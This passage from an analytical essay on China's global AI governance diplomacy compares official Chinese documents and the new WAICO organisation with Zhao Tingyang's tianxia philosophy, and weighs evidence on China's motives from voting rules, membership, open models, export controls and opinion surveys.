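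Xi brought the slogan into technology policy in December 2015, when he told an internet conference in Wuzhen that countries should build a community of common destiny in cyberspace. The first principle he listed was respect for "cyber sovereignty", a country's right to govern the internet within its borders. Xi had therefore already paired the slogan with sovereignty when Chinese officials began to write about governing AI.

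### Five documents

Xi announced China's first major proposal on AI governance in October 2023. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty, test AI systems according to their level of risk and keep AI under human control. It also supports talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI.

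The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) encourages each country to make AI laws that suit its own conditions and supports the UN as the main channel for global governance. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more practical. Its thirteen points cover data centres, electricity, technical standards and help for poorer countries, and they back two new UN bodies: a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.

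Five weeks later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a broader proposal, the *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025). It lists AI among several areas in urgent need of rules and names five "core concepts", beginning with sovereign equality. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026) was the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

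The table counts three sets of words in the official English versions.

| Document | "Community with a shared future" | "Sovereign" or "sovereignty" | "Tianxia" or "all under heaven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Shanghai Declaration, 2024** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Global Governance Initiative, 2025** | 3 | 4 | 0 |
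| **Xi's speech, 2026** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for sovereignty are less significant than they look, because the Shanghai Declaration expresses the idea without using the word. It affirms every country's right to "independent development" and tells suppliers of AI to follow the laws of the countries they sell to. The 2026 conference's closing statement, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), includes respect for sovereignty among WAICO's principles.

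Chinese officials may leave the slogan out of a text on AI to win wider support, because some governments dislike it. In 2020 the United States, India and four other countries objected to the words "shared vision of a common future" in a draft UN declaration because they sounded too much like the slogan. The Shanghai Declaration doesn't use the slogan but ends with a similar phrase, "the common future of mankind".

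### What an English word count misses

At the United Nations in 2015, Xi quoted *tianxia wei gong*, a classical line that Sun Yat-sen had used as a slogan. The official English version was "a world truly shared by all", so searching it for "tianxia" would miss the allusion. In his next sentence, Xi listed the common values of mankind as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The 2023 initiative repeats that list in the same order but leaves out the classical line.

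Xi's 2026 speech doesn't contain *tianxia* in Chinese either, but it borrows from a four-part motto that does, by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong. Xi described a garden of civilizations in which each values its own beauty and all share in one another's, which are Fei's words. He left out the last part of the motto, *tianxia datong* ("all under heaven in great unity"), which many Chinese listeners could have supplied.

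Fei's motto is probably the clearest echo of tianxia in the AI documents. It can't have come from Zhao, because Fei composed it in 1990, ten years before Zhao's first article on tianxia.

Other matches in wording are accidental. Xi's speech contains *gongsheng*, the key term of Ren's theory of symbiosis, but he used it to describe companies thriving together in the Chinese economy. The 2025 action plan calls for "compatibility", Zhao's preferred translation of *he*, but it means compatibility between software products.

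"Coexistence" is a more important false friend. In Chinese diplomacy it usually recalls the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India agreed on in 1954. The first is mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, and another is non-interference, so a diplomat who calls for coexistence is usually asking other countries to stay out of China's affairs. The diplomatic term is *gongchu*, "getting along together". Zhao's ontology instead uses *gongzai*, "being together", to argue that nobody's affairs are fully separate.

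The white paper describes countries as "aboard a single giant ship of shared future", an image close to Zhao's comparison of his system to Noah's Ark. Both express the idea that passengers on one ship can't escape a danger to it. That idea is much older than either image and doesn't determine who should lead.

### Common values and common benefits

Zhao said in the 2024 interview that tianxia is neither a community nor a form of diplomacy. The interviewer had called it a "community of all countries" (translated) and asked how it might apply to Chinese foreign policy. Zhao didn't mention the official slogan, and he may only have been correcting the question. But a community in his sense needs common values, and the Chinese documents call for them, so the government's "community" fits his use of the word and is different from tianxia.

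Xi said in Shanghai that "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI, whereas Zhao would rather a powerful machine had no values at all. Xi's position is more practical, but the six common values, which include "freedom" and "justice", are too broad to determine which aims developers should give AI. Governments with very different ideas of democracy can endorse all six.

Xi also said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of each country's culture. This resembles Zhao's compatibility, except that the cultures belong to countries. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, contributor Johanna Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting a language model that Taiwan is building on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters. Xi's wording doesn't commit Beijing to supporting it, because Beijing does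 not regard Taiwan as a country.

China's official texts come closest to Zhao's ideas on the treatment of outsiders. The 2023 initiative opposes "exclusive groups" and drawing ideological lines to hold back other countries' AI. The Global Governance Initiative rejects exclusionary arrangements in general. These passages fit the principle of "no outside", and they also serve China's interests, because American export controls deny it the best chips.

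In some of the same documents, however, the government treats some actors as outsiders. In the 2025 concept paper, it promises to join hands with "all progressive forces in the world", which implies that there are other forces. In the white paper, it accuses "a certain major power" of abandoning international agreements and paralysing the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. This is closer to the ordinary language of rivalry than to Zhao's art of turning enemies into friends, although some of the criticism is accurate and a government can criticize a rival without making it an enemy.

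Shared benefit is the easiest point to agree on. The official formula is "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefit". Xi warned against creating a "new historical injustice" in AI and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. That is seven or eight places a year for each of about 130 countries. He also promised regional centres for AI applications and a weather warning system for 30 countries.

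Zhao's Confucian improvement is stricter because it lets one party gain from a change only if every party gains. None of the five documents contains such a rule. The official formula would allow a Chinese company to release a model that made some poor countries worse off, whether or not the government made up for it with aid elsewhere.

### Who decides, and within what limits

The 2023 initiative calls for decisions by consensus, and the Global Governance Initiative says that all countries should decide global affairs as equals. Both count countries, whereas Zhao's smart democracy would start by counting people. A vote among equal states could easily produce the opposite result from a vote among equal people, because the less populous half of the UN's members together have well under a tenth of the world's population.

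Requiring consensus on AI rules would also protect powerful states, because China and the United States could each block a rule they dislike. Neither could do so in Zhao's scheme, so in this respect the official proposal would constrain China less.

The Shanghai Declaration comes a little closer to *minxin*, the people's heart, by recommending public consultations and social surveys on AI. These would inform governments but have no power to overrule them.

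The documents have grown more specific about the risks of dangerous technology. All of them call for AI that people can control or supervise, except the concept paper, which deals with AI only briefly. In July 2026 Xi added that governments must keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, believes this was his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular. She cautions that "controllable" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, so the speech doesn't show that China's leaders share Zhao's fear of superintelligence. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, points out that safety used to come at the end of such speeches and has moved up as Chinese models have approached the frontier.

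None of the five documents identifies a kind of AI that no one may build. The white paper refers to a "red line of security and ethics" without defining it. Zhao's philosophy rules out any technology capable of destroying humanity, while the 2023 initiative gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI". These positions are compatible only if the equal right excludes such technology for every country.

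### Sovereignty and the United Nations

The Global Governance Initiative calls sovereign equality "the foremost premise of global governance", and the white paper calls it the "supreme norm" between states. In the concept paper, sovereign equality includes freedom from outside interference and each country's right to choose its own social system and development path. The 2023 initiative applies the principle to trade in AI. Its Chinese text, reproduced by the legal scholar Backer (2024) in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, says that suppliers should respect the buyer country's sovereignty, obey its laws and accept the jurisdiction of its courts and regulators. The ministry's English version omits the requirement to accept that jurisdiction.

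China's official AI texts give small countries a right to refuse, which Zhao's theory doesn't clearly offer. A small country can cite these texts when it declines a Chinese AI system or Chinese ideas about how to govern one.

But the same right would defeat Zhao's purpose. Suppose inspectors suspect that a government is training an AI system able to design new viruses, and the government won't let them in. Zhao's world layer would have authority over AI and could presumably overrule the refusal. Under the official principles, the inspectors would need the government's consent, either at the time or in an earlier treaty. The one general exception is a binding decision of the UN Security Council, which China, the United States and three other countries can each veto, so states are less equal in practice than the documents suggest.

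Beijing and Zhao also disagree about the United Nations. Beijing calls it the "main channel" for governing AI and the "core platform" for global governance, while Zhao sees it as little more than a place for bargaining. The government acknowledges some of the UN's failings, including resolutions that nobody carries out, but it wants to make the existing institutions more effective and give developing countries more say in them. The concept paper rejects creating "another framework outside the current international system", and the white paper says the world doesn't need to replace that system entirely. Zhao's world layer would be a new framework by any ordinary reading.

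None of the five documents describes a future stage in which sovereignty would stop being the first principle. The official programme could still be read as a first stage towards Zhao's tianxia, because the 2023 initiative supports discussing an international AI institution, and states could give such a body more power over time, as European states did with theirs. The programme and Zhao's theory conflict over AI, but not over most domestic affairs, which Zhao leaves to states.

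Zhao doesn't claim the official programme as a first stage of tianxia, either. He told his interviewer that every current international strategy still belongs to *Realpolitik*, the politics of power and interest. He said diplomacy is sometimes "the longest path between two points" (translated), because it often just postpones a crisis. When asked how his theory might affect the international order, he said this wasn't yet clear, since the theory rejects international politics as such. Ren's gongsheng theory, with its partnerships and non-intervention, matches the government's texts on sovereignty much better than Zhao's theory does.

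### The appeal to Chinese wisdom

Some Chinese commentators associate the AI initiative with "Chinese wisdom". In 2024 a state social science website published five essays on the initiative under the heading "Providing a Chinese solution", with an introduction stating that it had "contributed Chinese wisdom". Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, used "Chinese wisdom" in the title of one of the essays. In official Chinese, however, the phrase often appears beside "Chinese solution" and can mean any idea from China, including a recent one.

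Two of the other essays, which Backer reproduces in full, do not draw on the classics. Lang Ping, who works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, as Zhao does, interprets the initiative as a way to build the community with a shared future. She says a country's AI policy falls under its own sovereign jurisdiction, and wants global governance to unite national policies under a common standard. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, argues from China's experience as a developing country that has lived through rapid technological change.

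The same is true of more recent writing. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao 2026) calls the 2023 initiative the "normative foundation" for the practical measures that followed, and defends it on grounds of fairness, development and the problems caused by conflicting national rules. Xue Lan said in the People's Daily interview translated by Tracking People's Daily that a vulnerability in one country's AI could set off a chain reaction worldwide, so countries can't each just sweep the snow from their own doorstep, as a Chinese proverb puts it. This is very close to Zhao's argument for internalizing the world, but Xue based it on the nature of the risk and concluded that the UN should be the main channel.

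Powell (2026), a foreign admirer, goes further than these Chinese scholars. *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* finds in Xi's speech both Daoist harmony and a "Digital Westphalia", an order of sovereign states named after the European peace treaties of 1648. Xi quoted neither Laozi nor Zhuangzi. His only quotation from an ancient book, about adapting to changing times, comes from a record of a Han dynasty debate over state monopolies. Powell's two descriptions are also in tension, because Laozi wanted people to view the world as a whole and a Westphalian order starts by dividing it into states.

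### Influence and motive

Shared words are good evidence of borrowing only if they are rare. Suppose officials who had studied Zhao and officials who had never heard of him would both write "shared benefit" in nine documents out of ten. Finding that phrase would not be evidence that the writer had studied Zhao. But if the first group would write "no outside" in one document out of ten and the second in one out of a thousand, finding it would raise the odds that the writer had studied Zhao a hundredfold.

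None of the five documents uses "no outside", "world sovereignty", "Confucian improvement" or any other phrase distinctive to Zhao. But on the same invented figures, an official who had studied him would leave out "no outside" nine times out of ten, so its absence is only weak evidence against his influence. Drafts, or testimony from their drafters, would be much better evidence than the finished texts.

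Even if the texts were proven to borrow tianxia ideas, the motive would remain uncertain. Xi quotes the classics on many subjects, and the Party's main newspaper has published collections of his quotations, so a classical phrase in a speech on AI is partly just his style. *Shaping AI's Future?*, a study of China's role in AI governance, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on philosophy. Chinese scholars and officials gradually gave up the advice to "keep a low profile", especially after the financial crisis of 2008, and came to agree that China should help write international rules. AI was attractive because institutions to govern it did not exist yet, whereas those for finance were decades old. By the time of the study, Chinese scholars were discussing how to offer "Chinese solutions" and "wisdom" on AI.

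This explains why the government wanted a distinctive vocabulary for AI, and it fits the texts' emphasis on sovereignty better than Zhao's theory does. It doesn't show that the vocabulary is insincere. An official can want China to have more influence and also believe that AI should benefit everyone, and would probably write the same sentences with or without that belief.

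## How China's AI diplomacy behaves and how other countries see it

China's conduct is better evidence of its aims than its documents are. Many critics think the documents' inclusive language is a cover for spreading Chinese technology and the Communist Party's ideas about controlling it. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing wants the values and standards that govern AI elsewhere to mirror its own authoritarian norms, but adds that any leading power tries to spread its approach.

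### What each account predicts

If China is building an inclusive order, it should sometimes have to accept results it dislikes, but if its talk of inclusion hides self-interest, the arrangements should favour China wherever something important is at stake.

| | An inclusive order | A cover for state interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes** | Other members can bind China | China has a veto, or the votes bind nobody |
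| **Costs** | China pays more than poorer members | Aid comes back to China as contracts |
| **Membership** | Rivals can join on equal terms | Beijing keeps rivals out or gives them no real say |
| **Technology** | Buyers can compare and change suppliers | Chinese products and standards have a built-in advantage |
| **Diplomacy** | Members are free to oppose Beijing elsewhere | Members are expected to vote with Beijing elsewhere |

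Much of what a government does fits both accounts. A free machine learning course helps the engineer who takes it, and may also leave her more familiar with Chinese software than American. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where China would have to give something up.

### WAICO's votes, money and powers

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the first 29 countries signed its founding Agreement a year later. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the Agreement creates a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it can't, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend.

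China therefore has no formal veto, unlike the United States at the International Monetary Fund. If all 38 founding members voted, China would need 12 allies to block a proposal. If only the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes could pass a proposal over China's objection. China also has much less weight in the Council than it would in the public vote of Zhao's smart democracy, because more than two-fifths of the people in the member countries are Chinese.

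Magliveras worries that a handful of countries could write WAICO's rules of procedure before the rest join. He is right that this could happen, because the Agreement comes into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, and both would have to agree to carry a decision, since two-thirds of two rounds up to two. His calculation that a single vote could carry a decision holds only if the other member abstains. China was the first to ratify, as the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported on 9 November 2026.

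The Council will set each member's contribution using the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may consider how developed a country is. This should make poorer members pay less, but the Agreement doesn't fix the shares. WAICO can also accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. So a Chinese AI company could help fund an organisation that matches AI buyers with sellers, although an American company could offer to do the same.

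WAICO's official functions include matching supply with demand, training, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source software, and cooperating with the United Nations. All of its work is civilian, and none of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting laboratories or punishing members. China Central Television reported that joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints (translated) on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

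So the other members could outvote China but would have little power to make it comply. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. Even then, a member that disliked them could leave with a year's notice. This arrangement is much closer to Ren's partnerships between sovereign states than to Zhao's world authority.

### Who joined and who stayed out

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 37 of WAICO's members. It places 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). It cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population. Current population figures suggest that they have about 40%, and that the members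 other than China have less than a quarter.

The list includes no member of the European Union or the G7 group of rich democracies. India is also missing, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, suggests that India objected to Pakistan's membership and prefers European-style regulation. India's border dispute with China and its hopes of leading developing countries on AI are at least as likely to have mattered.

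A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each text emphasised five themes, from 0 to 1, and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

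WAICO scored +2, the UN's new AI bodies 0, and the European Union's AI Act −2. Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative both opened membership to every country and clearly emphasized sovereignty and development. The formula is slightly lopsided, because a text that gave full weight to all five themes would score 3 − 2 = +1. A body can therefore score above zero without neglecting rights. However, the purposes Magliveras lists for WAICO include safety and ethics but not human rights.

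Guey and colleagues also made three predictions that the signing allows us to check:

- WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries with little presence in Western-led bodies.
- It would set no political test for membership.
- It would have few members in common with the Global Partnership on AI, a group that ties its work to human rights and democratic values.

The first and third have come true, with only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonging to both organisations. The second is true of the text, which opens membership to all states and lists no criteria. But the Council must approve each application, and Taiwan could not apply unless the members accepted it as a state.

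These results are weak evidence about motive, because an organisation would attract poor countries whether it was created to help them or to find customers among them.

Critics often contrast China's promises of equality with its behaviour in the South China Sea. The Philippines challenged China's claim to historic rights there, and in 2016 an international tribunal rejected the claim. China refused to accept the ruling. The Philippines isn't on SESEC's list, but Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei, whose claims in the sea also conflict with China's, have joined. They apparently think they can resist China over territory while accepting its help with AI.

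### Training places, open models and Chinese chips

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans to provide its 5,000 promised training places through cooperation centres linked to groups such as ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS. If WAICO's other 37 members shared all the places equally, each would get about 27 a year for five years. That many trainees could make a real difference to a small country's ministry but wouldn't be enough to create an AI industry.

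Yao (2026), in the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, argues that cooperation should go beyond selling equipment or running short courses, and that it should leave developing countries able to build AI for themselves without new forms of dependence.

One of the report's own examples, Malaysia, shows how hard this is. Yao presents it as the first country in Southeast Asia with a complete "sovereign" AI system. A Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs the system on Chinese chips and uses open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while a Malaysian laboratory adapts models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The models give Malaysia some independence, because its engineers can keep running and changing the copies they have downloaded even if relations with Beijing break down. But the chips don't, because they wear out and Malaysia will have to buy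 replacements. A Malaysian data centre using American chips would have the same problem.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the best evidence against the idea that China only wants to make others depend on it. Moonshot released one of the strongest, Kimi K3, just before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and Chatham House cites a figure of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. A supplier can't take back a model once someone has downloaded it. The economist Alicia García Herrero points out that suppliers can't easily charge for these models either, and she doubts that Chinese companies can earn enough from them to keep competing. Her comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European think tank CEIAS.

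García Herrero, though, sees China's open models as a way to take customers from American companies and make Chinese systems the global default, rather than as generosity. A hospital in Kenya that gets a good free model still benefits, even if China's main purpose is to weaken OpenAI.

Beijing may also decide to restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. If China closed access after other countries had come to rely on new versions, the state-interest account would look much stronger, though Beijing might have a good safety reason for closing it.

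Basu also worries that a Chinese model might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use it. Open weights make such censorship easier to remove. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer political questions that the original avoided. But a government that dislikes protests may prefer to leave the censorship in place.

Some Chinese writers are open about the strategic value of China's AI diplomacy. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, describes the spread of Chinese AI as a strategy. Yao's report makes the point more gently, calling China's provision of AI as a public good "an important variable in global governance".

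Such a strategy could lead to a "digital tianxia", a group of countries that rely on Chinese models, chips and standards as tributary kings once relied on the Chinese calendar. Sharing a calendar was useful to everyone, but it also showed that China was at the centre. Zhao's tianxia is supposed to have no such centre, so a digital tianxia of this kind would be closer to the imperial order than to his theory.

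### Standards and surveillance

Technical standards can give a supplier an advantage that buyers hardly notice. Suppose twenty countries agree on a format for the data that traffic cameras send to an AI system. If a Chinese company's cameras already use that format, its competitors will have to redesign theirs. The countries still benefit, because cameras from different companies will work together.

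In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were helping to write standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Developing countries often adopt the agency's standards as national policy. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. SESEC asks whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice, but nobody can tell until WAICO produces some standards.

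The record on surveillance is much longer. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Steven Feldstein, 2019) found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find the same pattern in AI purchases from the United States.

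This trade is the clearest case in which Chinese AI exports fail Zhao's standards. The Chinese company gains a sale and the foreign government gains control, but people who can no longer protest safely are worse off. A Confucian improvement requires that they gain too. Counting only governments hides this problem, since both governments agreed to the deal.

It doesn't follow that China imposes its methods on others. Basu thinks that online censorship and shutdowns have spread mainly for domestic reasons, and names two democracies, India and Indonesia, among the countries that use them. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS discussion, is more worried about gradual influence. He thinks that institutions that train officials and set standards slowly change what governments regard as normal. WAICO could have this effect without replacing any existing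 body.

### What the United States does

American officials also want other countries to depend on their technology, and they say so more bluntly. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, telling a 2026 summit in New Delhi, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The "stack" is everything from the chips to the finished models. Basu says the diplomatic part of the US government's AI Action Plan amounts to countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

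The United States has also used its control of technology to limit other countries' choices. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could break American export rules. A few days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would use these chips, but her government quickly distanced itself from the announcement.

Since 19 November 2026, a newer and broader US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting time abroad on chips they couldn't import, and the rule closes that gap in the chip controls. A data centre in a country that took no part in making the rule may now need US permission to serve a Chinese customer.

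The United States has a serious reason for the rule, since advanced AI has military uses, but the rule also burdens others. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Users of its free models in poor countries would then also wait longer for new versions.

Customers of American companies can also lose access without warning. The legal website Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned in July. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks such sudden changes could make China look like the more stable partner. Yan's moral realism predicts this kind of advantage for a reliable supplier.

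China has not always been reliable, either. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths, metals that the electronics industry needs. The controls covered some products made entirely outside China. China suspended the controls for a year after a deal with Washington.

The Chinese and US governments both exploit other countries' dependence. China's AI diplomacy is currently more inclusive in form, partly because China is trying to win countries over while the United States is trying to protect a lead. If their positions were reversed, each might behave as the other does now. The rivalry has left some room for cooperation. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries with AI, which the United States co-sponsored.

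### How governments and people see it

According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that every nation needs "a seat at the table". *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, is more skeptical. It describes the conference as an attempt to unite developing countries around China's vision, and WAICO as a tool for coordinating them.

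A country can join without choosing a side. Basu observed before the signing that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively and remain open to the European Union and the United States. Thirty-seven countries signed alongside China, more than this caution suggested, but signing committed them to very little. Thailand's prime minister went to Shanghai, but Thailand isn't on SESEC's list of members.

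These are the opinions of governments, but Zhao's test of legitimacy is *minxin*, the people's heart. Surveys are better evidence of what people think than a minister's signature.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. The median share with at least some trust was 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. That is a poor result for a government that wants to lead on AI's rules. But ten of the 25 countries are in Europe, and only four (Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa) are on SESEC's list of WAICO members, so the results mostly reflect opinion in countries that stayed out of WAICO.

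The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks people across Southeast Asia whether ASEAN should choose China or the United States if it had to align with one of them. The share choosing China rose from 39% in 2023 to just over 50% in 2024, then fell to 48% in 2025. In 2025, more than 70% of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China, while more than 80% in the Philippines chose the United States. Most Vietnamese respondents also chose the United States, yet Vietnam joined WAICO.

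ISEAS surveyed about 1,300 people in 2023 and about 2,000 in each of the next two years, drawn from government, business, universities, the media and civil society, so the results reflect the opinions of well-informed people, not of whole populations. Respondents also had to make a choice that most of the region's governments are trying to avoid. When asked more directly about trust in 2025, about 37% were confident that China would "do the right thing" for the world, compared with 47% for the United States and 67% for Japan.

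China did much better in the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, a survey of more than 110,000 people in 100 countries for the Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation. China's net rating (positive minus negative views) was +14, while that of the United States was −5, down from +22 a year earlier. The survey covered far more of the developing world than Pew's, but it measured views of countries in general rather than views about AI.

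The surveys are relevant to *minxin* because they can provide evidence against a government's claim to have the world's support. They can't establish *minxin* in Zhao's sense, however, because they measure what people want rather than what they need. A 27-point fall in America's score in one year looks more like a reaction to events than a settled judgement about who should govern the world. Trusting China to regulate AI is also different from supporting a world authority, and a person may do either without the other.

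Zhao has always treated behaviour as stronger evidence than votes. Hundreds of millions of downloads suggest that people are freely adopting Chinese AI, but using a country's software doesn't mean accepting its leadership. A single developer can also download the same model many times, and most developers probably choose it because it is good and cheap.

### Which predictions hold

The inclusive account's most important prediction was that other members could bind China, and so far it has failed. WAICO's members can vote, but the organization has no power over anyone's laboratories. The Chinese government hasn't proposed giving it such power, and officials present the lack of new constraints as a reason to join. But China didn't give itself a veto, as it might have if it had mainly wanted control.

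The written rules fit the prediction that rivals could join, but it will remain untested until a country such as India or the United States applies. It is also too early to judge the costs, because the Council hasn't set the contributions and the training programme has barely begun.

The evidence on technology is mixed. Chinese companies benefit when WAICO introduces them to buyers, and surveillance exports have served governments at the expense of their citizens. But open models give buyers a freedom that a supplier intent on control would have withheld. It is too early to say whether Chinese standards will dominate or whether WAICO members will vote with Beijing at the United Nations. Even if all 38 founding members did, they make up only about a fifth of the UN's membership and would need many other countries to win a vote.

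China hides little of this, so "cover" is the least accurate part of the charge. The Agreement lists matching buyers with sellers as a function, and Chinese scholars discuss the strategic benefits in public. China is pursuing its own interests by offering other countries things they want. Zhao's principles don't forbid that, but they require attention to the people who lose out. Neither WAICO nor any of China's other AI programmes yet gives those people a way to object.
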